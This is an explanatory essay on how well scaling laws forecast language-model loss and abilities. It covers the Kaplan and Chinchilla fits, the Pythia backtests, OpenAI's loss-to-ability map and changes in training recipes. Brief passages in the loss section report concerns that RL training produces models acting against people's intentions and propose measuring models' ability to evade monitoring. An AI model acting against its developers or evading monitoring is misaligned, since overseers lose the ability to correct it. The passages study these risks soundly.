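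Some of that disagreement comes from careless fitting. They calculated that the usual procedure returned curves with fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search would reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. On an artificial set of pilots, they used a method that provably finds every curve within 1% of the best fit, and two of those curves still differed 74.6-fold in compute.

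One of the four sets is Marin's Delphi, whose forecast was off by only 0.2%. The same runs can therefore support a very accurate forecast and much worse ones that fit them about as well. The Delphi team had much better reason to trust its curve because of its check on held-out runs than because of the quality of the fit.

Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness by making several independent estimates of one scaling law, each from 128 runs at four sizes between 4 million and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimated floor "varies wildly" from one sample to another. They conclude that a floor estimate isn't reliable until the loss has visibly begun to flatten. A company that waits for this has already used most of the compute that the forecast was meant to save.

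The assumed floor can even change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. One rescales the signals before each processing step and the other rescales them after. Rescaling before was better over the sizes they tested. When they extended the curves, rescaling after eventually overtook it if each version had its own floor, but never did if they assumed a common floor.

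### Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-known disagreement in the field is also about what happens to a good fit outside its range. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, published the first influential scaling laws for language models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published different ones and used them to train a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. Both groups related loss to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

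Kaplan: L = (A_N/N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D/D)^(α_D)

Chinchilla: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann's formula includes a floor, E, below which the loss cannot fall, and Kaplan's does not. The two teams also disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.73. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so each grows as the square root of compute.

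| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters | Chinchilla: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (one generation) | 29-fold | 3.5-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 10,000-fold (two generations) | 830-fold | 12-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |

After one generation, a developer following Kaplan would have a model nearly three times as large as a developer following Chinchilla would. After two, the model would be more than eight times as large and trained on about an eighth as much text. Lourie and colleagues say that developers undertrained several early large models, including GPT-3, as a result.

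Kaplan's fit was reasonable for the models it was based on. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses Chinchilla's formula to simulate the losses of 20 models in Kaplan's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. It counts parameters as Kaplan's team did, leaving out the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers and makes up a much larger share of a tiny model than of a big one. An exponent fitted to the simulated models comes out close to Kaplan's 0.73. The two laws therefore mostly agree about small models, and the mistake was to assume that the slope fitted to them would hold at larger sizes. Researchers have since traced other parts of the disagreement to how long each team warmed up the learning rate and how well it tuned its small models.

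The choice of formula still matters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports tests in which all the pilots had the same number of tokens per parameter and the task was to predict models with other ratios. Kaplan's formula explained about half of the variation in those models' losses, and Chinchilla's explained 78%. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both. On one large grid of runs, it explained only slightly more of the variation than Chinchilla's (99.8% against 99.5%), but its error on models larger than those in the fit was about a third of Chinchilla's. The two formulas did about equally badly at the far corner of the grid, where both model size and data were outside the fitted range.

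### Chinchilla's error bars

Hoffmann's team published far too narrow a confidence interval for the exponent a, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. One of the team's three methods put a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of about 240 runs from the colours in a published chart, refitted the formula and got an interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

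The cause was a small mistake in the fitting code. Hoffmann's team estimated the interval with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the runs, fits the law to each and measures the spread of the results. Their code averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped almost immediately. Each new fit ended near its starting point, so the fits were all close together. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation.

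*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports an independent check, again from the published chart, with an interval about 0.045 wide. It adds that an interval can also look too precise if every bootstrap fit starts from the parameters found by the original fit. A company's error bars could be too narrow for either reason, and an outsider who sees only the final interval can't tell.

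The slip affected the forecast as well as its error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues' best estimate of a was 0.513, against the original 0.454. A developer using the lower value would build a model 24% too small after one generation of growth and about a third of the right size after four. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82. At 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both sets of constants give a loss of 2.53. At Chinchilla's own size, with 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.92 and the corrected ones 1.97. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, they give 1.81 and 1.89. As in the invented example, the two laws nearly agree for small models and diverge for larger ones. Here, though, the corrected law fits the runs significantly better, so a more careful fit would have avoided the error.

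The central finding still holds. The new fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and the results of its other two methods. The faulty fit implied about 70.

### A backtest on the Pythia models

Companies publish few forecasts and may prefer to publish the successful ones. A backtest avoids this problem because the researcher uses only smaller models to forecast a known result and reports the error at every distance.

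*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies scaling laws using Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so the family covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The paper uses eight copies per size, leaving out some that earlier work had found abnormal.

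They tested every copy on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their measure was pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They fitted the average pass rate to a formula like OpenAI's for GPT-4, with a floor added:

−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α)

The target was the 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training, which took about 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. The team fitted the formula to all the copies below a compute limit, forecast the target, then repeated this with higher limits.

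On GSM8K, forecasts for one attempt or a hundred attempts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, which is one generation. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 1.5 orders. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable. Even the reliable forecasts had errors of around 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate, so if the true pass rate is 10%, the forecast might be anywhere from 8% to 13%.

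The reach may be shorter at 10,000 attempts partly because the test set has only 128 problems. By then the models have solved nearly all of the GSM8K problems, and each additional one has a large effect on the logarithm. Going from 124 solved problems to 125 changes the left side of the formula by a quarter.

The fitted floor can also mislead. For a single attempt at GSM8K, E₀ was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above about 14%. Models trained by newer methods solve almost all of these problems. The floor may have been right for Pythia's recipe, but it does not hold for language models in general.

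### Why the GPT-4 forecast reached further

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems extrapolated across three orders of magnitude of compute instead of two, probably partly because its pilot models were better. The Pythia checkpoints came from partly finished runs, and all the model sizes trained on the same number of tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model ended with 25 tokens per parameter and the smaller ones with hundreds or thousands, so many of the points in the fit came from models that split their compute badly between parameters and tokens.

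OpenAI's way of averaging also helped. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the problems' pass rates, while Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of the average pass rate. If every problem follows a power law with the same exponent, the average of the logarithms follows one too, but the logarithm of the average doesn't.

If a model passes an easy problem 61% of the time and a hard one 0.7% of the time, and the power law's exponent is 0.1, a model with a thousandth of the compute passes them 37% and almost 0% of the time. OpenAI's average, the mean of the negative log pass rates, is twice as large for the small model as for the large one, which matches the power law. The negative log of the average pass rate is only 1.4 times as large, because the easy problem accounts for nearly all of that average. As compute grows and the hard problem starts to matter, the second measure's curve steepens,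 and a forecast made from small models misses the change.

Sorting the problems by difficulty helped too, because it made each group more uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection improves forecasts, and they leave the question of which step helps most to future work. OpenAI published only one such forecast, for one benchmark, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the method fails at the same distance.

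Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a different predictor, the probability that a model assigns to the worked solutions included in many benchmarks. Measuring it doesn't require the model to solve anything. On GSM8K, the constants linking this probability to the pass rate stayed stable even when the team fitted them to models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, a gap of two and a half generations.

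This result is easy to overstate. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from compute, slightly better for few attempts and slightly worse for many. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only about two orders of magnitude. The formula also calculates the pass rate from the large model's probabilities, which nobody can measure before training that model. A forecaster would first have to predict them by extending some other curve over the same distance.

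### Forecasting a range instead of a number

A company that can't find the floor can still show how much its forecast depends on it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) does this by repeating the fit at many candidate floors and reporting the range of results. The floor can't be higher than the lowest loss that any model has already reached on the same text. In the worked example, that upper limit is 1.23 and the pilots give no useful lower limit, so the company would have to forecast a wide range. According to the paper, such a range reflects only the uncertainty about the floor, not sampling noise or systematic errors.

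Zhao and Ren draw a 90% band around a forecast from simulated pilots, and the band widens with distance even though they take the floor and the power law as given. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is correlated with the errors in the amplitude and exponent, so one can't calculate it separately and add it on.

If the forecaster in the worked example knew from another source that the exponent was 0.1, the two end pilots alone would locate the floor to within about 0.02, even with scatter. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate such an exponent from the text itself. The statistical link between two words weakens as the distance between them grows. With more training data, a model can detect fainter links and use words further back. The paper measures how fast the links weaken (exponent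 β) and how fast the next word becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context (exponent γ). The loss should then fall with the amount of data at an exponent of γ/(2β).

This matched the measured slopes for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. But the theory applies only when data, not model size, is the limit, and both datasets are tiny compared with a frontier model's training data. It also doesn't predict the floor. The research is promising, but a company could not yet use it to plan a large run.

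Bayesian methods handle all of these unknowns together. The forecaster starts with a wide set of possible curves, gives more weight to those that fit the pilots and reports the spread of their predictions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network to do this in one step. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some with sudden changes of slope and some that rise before falling again. The network learned to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part.

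Tests on real curves compared the method with others that fit a formula. Its typical error was about 2.8% on image-recognition curves, against 4.1% for the best single-curve method, and 1.9% against 2.2% on language curves. Its advantage was largest on curves that rise and fall, where a fitted formula may predict that the loss will keep rising forever. Older methods did better on some simple curves, such as machine translation curves.

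The artificial curves have an important limitation for long-range forecasts. When the visible part of a curve was falling at its end, the researchers never put a new change of slope in the part the network had to predict. They reasoned that almost anything could happen after such a change, so allowing for it would make the ranges uselessly wide. This is sensible for short extrapolations, but a company's loss curve is nearly always falling, so the network's range for a model several generations away leaves out the possibility that the slope will change before then.

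## From a predicted loss to predicted abilities

To predict a model's abilities from its predicted loss, a lab needs a way to relate loss to abilities. The simplest is a list of loss levels and the abilities that appeared at each.

Pilot runs can't show which abilities will come with a predicted loss. A pilot's loss is nearly always higher than that of models people already use, so testing one only shows what weak models can do. To learn what a model with a loss of 0.70 can do, someone has to train one, put it through the RL stage and test it. The known relationship between loss and abilities therefore covers only models that exist, and forecasting the abilities of a better one means guessing. Forecasting loss also requires extrapolation, but scaling laws provide a formula that has worked over many orders of magnitude. Nobody has a similar formula for predicting abilities from loss.

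### OpenAI's map

Pachocki published the best-known mapping from loss to abilities with OpenAI's loss record. The middle column shows the typical probability that a model with each loss gives to the correct next token.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | new abilities in mathematics and security |
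| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative abilities (expected) |

GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation and write short programs. A model that gave the correct token only ten percentage points more probability than GPT-3.5 did began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Because small differences in loss can accompany very large differences in ability, a small error in forecasting the loss can lead to a large error in predicting abilities.

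In the previous section's worked example, a wrong floor made the forecast loss 2.5% too low after one generation and 6.6% too low after two. At a loss of 0.70, those errors would be about 0.018 and 0.046. Pachocki's window for the next set of abilities is 0.02 wide, and its upper edge is 0.06 below the loss level of the groundbreaking mathematics. After one generation, the error could be almost as large as the width of the window. After two, it could be about three-quarters of the gap in loss between the abilities a company has seen and the ones it expects.

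The map also rests on only 13 models from one company, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. If so, the first two rows of the table would not be comparable with the others.

OpenAI can link loss to abilities slightly further than the public can, because it has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, and its staff presumably know what that model can do. This takes the company only one model further and doesn't help it predict the abilities of the model after that.

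### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's complaint that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this map is largely fair, because Pachocki filled in every row of the table except the last after the models existed. A forecaster in 2023 might have correctly predicted that a later model would reach 0.76, but with only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the map, they would have had no way to infer that 0.76 corresponded to research mathematics.

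Yudkowsky's objection is too strong for abilities that small models already partly have. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems is a counterexample, although it was based on compute, not loss. The forecast excluded problems that no small model could solve, and the objection holds for those.

The last row is different because Pachocki wrote it down in advance. If OpenAI's models reach a loss of 0.70 and nothing much changes, that will count against the map. But "further transformative capabilities" is broad enough that almost any impressive result could count as a success. A much better test would be to name a set of problems that no model has solved and predict what share of them a model with that loss will solve.

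### What loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can complete a task. Suppose one in every hundred tokens of a program determines whether it works. If a better model raises its probability on those tokens from 10% to 50%, its loss on them falls by 1.61, but its average loss falls by only 0.016, about half the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A model could get the same reduction by assigning every ordinary token a 1.6% higher probability, and its programs would work hardly any more often.

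Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting but has reservations about relying on it alone. He explained them in reply to Pachocki, who proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each stay behind a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the three problems Kaplan sees.

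One problem is that loss misses what the RL stage adds. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so a mapping from loss to abilities misses the ability to reason at length.

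Kaplan also worries that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is, because changing how a model trains can raise its loss without making it less capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

In a milder version of this example, a company adds a meaningless token to a model with a loss of 0.76 and gives that token 10% of the probability at every position. The probability of every real token falls by a tenth, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to about 0.87, which is close to GPT-4.5's loss. If the company then sets its software to ignore the meaningless token, the model writes exactly what it would have written before.

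No forecaster would do this on purpose, but honest changes can have a similar effect. If a company puts less code in a model's training data, the model's loss on code will probably rise, even if it gets better at other things. The model's position on the map would then be misleading.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that if companies can't cross a limit in pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A shift toward RL would also make forecasts less reliable, because the new models would have had much more RL than the models the forecasts are based on.

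Kaplan suggests tracking three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company can only measure these on a finished model, so they would help it decide when to slow down, but not predict what the next model will do.

### A map with numbers

Ivanov turned the map into a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. A model gets a high score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. This lets Epoch AI compare models that haven't been tested on the same benchmarks.

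Ivanov collected 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A formula with two inputs, the base model's loss and the finished model's release date, accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores.

At the same loss, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that progress came from something other than a better base model, probably mostly better post-training. A forecast that ignores the date will therefore be too low. If compute grows fivefold a year, a generation takes just under three years, and in that time the score at a given loss would rise by about 20 points, more than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

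Ivanov's data also bear on a criticism of OpenAI's record by the philosopher Toby Ord, who pointed out that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may have improved more than their general ability. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all newer than the models' training data, and got much the same result with each.

The formula fits well, but it has been tested only on the models used to derive it, and Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's. It also predicts only an overall index score. Each of the 40 benchmarks may improve suddenly at a different loss, and their average would still rise fairly smoothly. Ivanov's good fit is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's objection. Someone could predict the index accurately without knowing which benchmark would improve next, and no particular score means that a model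 can, say, break into a bank.

Loss alone predicts one general ability quite well, namely how much work a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence showing that this ability closely follows the loss of the base model, although changes in architecture can raise it further.

### Long tasks and thresholds

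Abilities can appear suddenly because many useful tasks have a lot of steps. Suppose a model has to get all 50 steps of a task right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
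| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 steps |

Suppose a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed. A model that is 95% reliable at each step will rarely complete it, while one that is 99% reliable usually will. A forecaster who predicts 98% when the true figure is 99% will therefore wrongly conclude that the model usually fails. The reliability of an existing model is also hard to measure precisely. If a model scores 99% on 400 test steps, the standard error is about half a percentage point, and one standard error either way puts its success rate on the task between 47% and 78%.

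Taking logarithms connects this to OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4:

−log(success) = 50 × (−log p)

If the right side falls with compute as a power law, the left side does too, with the same exponent. The length of the task changes only the amplitude. Suppose the exponent is 0.1 and today's model has 95% reliability. Over the next three generations, reliability rises to 96.8%, 98.0% and 98.7%, and success on the task rises from 7.7% to 20%, 36% and 53%. The model reaches 50% success after about 2.8 generations. With an exponent of 0.12 it would take 2.4 generations, and with 0.08 it would take 3.6. An uncertainty of ±0.02 in the exponent therefore shifts the date of a useful product by more than a generation.

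Real tasks are easier than this because a model can notice a mistake and go back. A model with 98% reliability that fixes half its mistakes does as well as one with 99%, so its success rate rises from 36% to 61%. Developers can teach this kind of checking during the RL stage, so it may not show up in the loss at all.

Yann Dubois of OpenAI names reliability as one reason AI progress feels sudden in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview from the time of GPT-5.5. The example shows why that could be true even if nothing sudden happens in training. An improvement from 98% to 99% per step would look modest to engineers, but it would turn a tool that mostly fails for its users into one that mostly works.

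### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tests, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size, beyond which scores rose quickly. If abilities do emerge this way, companies can't predict them by extrapolating from small models and could be surprised by what they have built.

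Others replied that the jumps came from the way researchers measured them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) summarises the two main complaints, about the choice of metric and the use of too few samples. The 50-step task illustrates both. A metric that gives credit only for completing the whole task turns a smooth rise in per-step reliability into a sharp rise in score. And at 90% reliability per step, the model succeeds about once in 200 attempts, so a researcher who makes 100 attempts has a 60% chance of recording a zero.

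The critics are right that a sudden jump in a graph of scores is weak evidence of a sudden jump in the model's abilities. But this helps a forecaster only if there is another measure that improves more smoothly. For a programming task, one can count how many steps a small model gets right. For proving a new theorem, it is less clear what the steps are, and a forecaster would have to identify them before any model could complete the proof. Customers and governments also care whether a model can do the whole task, even if scores on it rise abruptly.

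Du and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, reported in 2024 that abilities become predictable only once the pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level. If so, pilots with a loss above that level provide almost no information about the ability, and running more of them won't help.

### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Schaeffer, who also led the Pythia backtest, looked for where predictability disappears. The team used five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always goes with a better score.

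They began with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. On the ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the answer choices, only 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to accuracy, which scores each question as right or wrong, lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

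The damage comes mainly from the wrong answers. Invented numbers for one question with two possible answers, given to four models of increasing size, show how:

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probability of wrong answer | Correct answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1% | 1.2% | 45% | wrong |
| Second | 3% | 4% | 43% | wrong |
| Third | 6% | 5% | 55% | right |
| Largest | 9% | 10% | 47% | wrong |

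The probability of the correct answer rises at every step, and a forecaster could easily extrapolate it. But a larger model also gets better at recognising plausible wrong answers, so the probability of the wrong answer rises too, and which of the two is more probable switches back and forth. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict both probabilities.

This result complicates the critics' case on emergence. Their usual remedy is to replace accuracy with a smoother metric, such as the Brier score, which measures how far the model's shares are from a perfect answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score was hardly more predictable than accuracy's other ingredients, because its inputs already include the wrong answers and are erratic.

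It also suggests why Meta's two-stage forecast for Llama 3 went well, since the only thing Meta had to forecast from the pilots alone was the probability of the correct answers, which is the predictable part. Averaging also helps, because a benchmark's accuracy is steadier than the result on any one question. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and colleagues showing that an average over dozens of benchmarks follows a clearer trend than a single task.

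### Predicting task scores directly

Some researchers skip the loss and fit a formula to the task scores themselves. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, used compute, C, and the length of the prompt, n, because a model does better when the prompt contains worked examples:

score = [1 − exp(−A·(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B·(n/n₀)^β)]

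Each bracket rises from 0 towards 1, so the score can't exceed 100%. The team multiplied the two brackets because a weak model can't make much use of extra examples. Another term cuts the score to zero when the prompt is longer than the model can read.

They fitted the six constants to 12 versions of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On those models, the average error was 1.0 points out of 100 for arithmetic, 3.7 for common-sense questions and 0.7 for translation. They then tested the formula on five other models. A positive number means the model did better than forecast.

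| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10²² | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10²² | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10²³ | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The formula's average error was 1.9 points on Llama-2-70B, which comes from the same family as the models in the fit and used about five times the compute of the larger one. On the other four models, from Google and Alibaba, the average error was 6.8 points. The largest error was on a model that used less compute than any in the fit, so distance in compute can't fully explain the errors. Differences between the developers' training recipes probably matter more.

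By Montgomery and colleagues' own figures, the five models in their test span a factor of about 80 in compute, slightly less than one generation, though they describe the test as covering three orders of magnitude. The largest model used only 13 times the compute of the largest Llama model in the fit. Errors of up to ten points therefore appeared little more than half a generation beyond the data, even though the formula was fitted to the same tasks it was meant to predict.

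## Changes in data, architecture and training method between generations

Montgomery and colleagues fitted a task formula to Llama 2 models, and it made its largest errors on models from other companies, which used different recipes. A company also changes its own recipe from one generation to the next. A scaling law describes the recipe of its pilot runs, so a law fitted today and extended by two generations predicts the loss of a model the company will almost certainly never build. The real model will have newer data, a newer architecture and more RL, and will usually perform better than forecast.

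### How a new recipe moves the curve

A better recipe can lower the amplitude, raise the exponent or lower the floor. All three reduce the loss, but they have very different effects far from the pilots. Take the worked example from earlier, L = 0.6 + 0.4·C^(−0.1), where C is compute relative to the next planned model and the largest pilot has a hundredth of that. Now suppose the company can choose between three improvements:

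- one lowers the amplitude from 0.4 to 0.358
- one raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.11 and leaves the largest pilot's loss unchanged
- one lowers the floor from 0.60 to 0.55

Each entry below is the number of times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one.

| Model size | Lower amplitude | Higher exponent | Lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pilot | 3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Next model (one generation on) | 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
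| Two generations on | 3 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| Three generations on | 3 | 4.0 | 43 |

A team that judged by its largest pilot would pick the lower amplitude, which is the worst of the three options by the bottom row. It would reject the higher exponent, which seems to have no effect in that pilot.

Training both recipes at several pilot sizes can help show which constant in the scaling law changed. If the new recipe has a lower floor, the gap in loss is the same at every size. If it has a lower amplitude, the gap shrinks as the models grow. If it has a higher exponent, it starts out worse and catches up. But real improvements shift all three constants a little at once, and pilots give a poor estimate of the floor even for a single recipe.

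Pilot runs can also only test a recipe that exists. A company usually has all or most of the recipe for its next training run, but it has to guess what its researchers will come up with for the run after that.

### Data

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, is the best public measurement of how much recipes have improved. Patel and Han took one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, cover architecture, optimiser, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered by a trained classifier.

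They then trained combinations of recipe and text at several scales up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the training text varied, comparing losses on one fixed test set would have been misleading. They instead scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random seeds.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in model recipes over the same length of time reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two hardly interacted. If the savings multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, or a little under a doubling of efficiency each year.

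Using the 12.0 to forecast a frontier model would be a mistake. 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of 10²⁵, so the result would have to hold across three generations, and Patel and Han give good reasons to think it doesn't. The choice of data matters a lot for a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model has capacity to spare and may do better on a huge, messy collection than on a small, clean one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times, with worse results than if it used more text of lower average quality. Frontier developers need even more text than the compute-optimal ratio implies, because they train relatively small models on up to 100 times as many tokens to make them cheap to run.

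Filtering the training text probably lowers the fitted amplitude at pilot scale and then loses its advantage as compute grows, so a forecast based on small pilots with heavily filtered text would be too optimistic.

Running out of text is worse because it raises the minimum loss a larger model can reach. In the Chinchilla formula, the term that depends on tokens stops shrinking once the number of tokens stops growing. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of this effect for a developer that has a 1-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens and puts any compute it can't use on new text into a larger model.

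| | Excess loss with enough new text | Excess loss with text fixed at 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| One generation later | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Two generations later | 0.012 | 0.030 |

The first generation still gets about three-quarters of the expected improvement, so a company might not notice a problem. The second gets only about a third. From there, the excess can't fall below 0.028, however large the model. The calculation ignores the option of repeating text, which would reduce the effect of the shortage somewhat.

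Ordinary pilots would not reveal a coming shortage of training text, because a run with a thousandth of the compute uses far less text than is available. A team can imitate the shortage by training its pilots repeatedly on a small, fixed dataset. This is useful for measuring how much repetition hurts small models, but it doesn't directly show how much it would hurt a much larger one.

The usual answer to a shortage of training text is synthetic text, which is written by AI models. Companies use it widely, but Patel and Han didn't test it. They call its value a crucial question because the web isn't growing fast enough to end the shortage on its own, though they say they have no active reason to think synthetic text will fail. Synthetic text also makes forecasting harder. Better models may write better training text, and the model that will write the text for the generation after next doesn't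 exist yet, so nobody can use its output in a pilot run.

### Architecture and optimiser

Patel and Han argue that the factor of 3.7 in six years understates the importance of model design, because much of the work on design went into making larger runs possible at all. As models, clusters and run lengths grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Mixture-of-experts designs, better placement of normalisation layers and faster attention code all eased these problems. Few of them arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment captures little of the benefit of these inventions. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run is a small example of what happens at scale. It became unstable, and a change to the attention mechanism stabilised it.

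Small pilots understate the value of architectures whose benefits grow with scale, whereas they exaggerate the value of careful data filtering. In Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, the compute saving grows from a factor of 1.1 to 4 over five orders of magnitude. If the old exponent was 0.1, the new one would be about 0.111, so the "higher exponent" column above shows roughly what a team with such a design would see.

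Davidson also describes how a company probably measures its own progress, again with invented numbers. The company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a better one in 2026 with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It finds from its 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well, so it records a roughly threefold efficiency gain. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from calculations like this one.

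The number includes some gain that appears only with the extra compute. To measure the gain at fixed compute, the company would also train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5. Davidson cares about the difference because it affects whether AI could keep improving without more chips. It also matters to a forecaster, because a gain that rises from 2.5 to 3 as compute triples should keep rising at the next scale, and a forecaster who treats it as constant will predict too high a loss.

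A team can measure the effect of a design change in advance if it runs pilots at several scales, including some large ones. Design changes are the easiest to forecast of those discussed here. But pilots can't reveal an instability that begins at scales beyond the largest pilot, or the gain from a design that nobody has thought of.

### The RL stage

RL leaves the fitted loss curve unchanged, so a loss forecast can be perfect and still say nothing about what RL will add.

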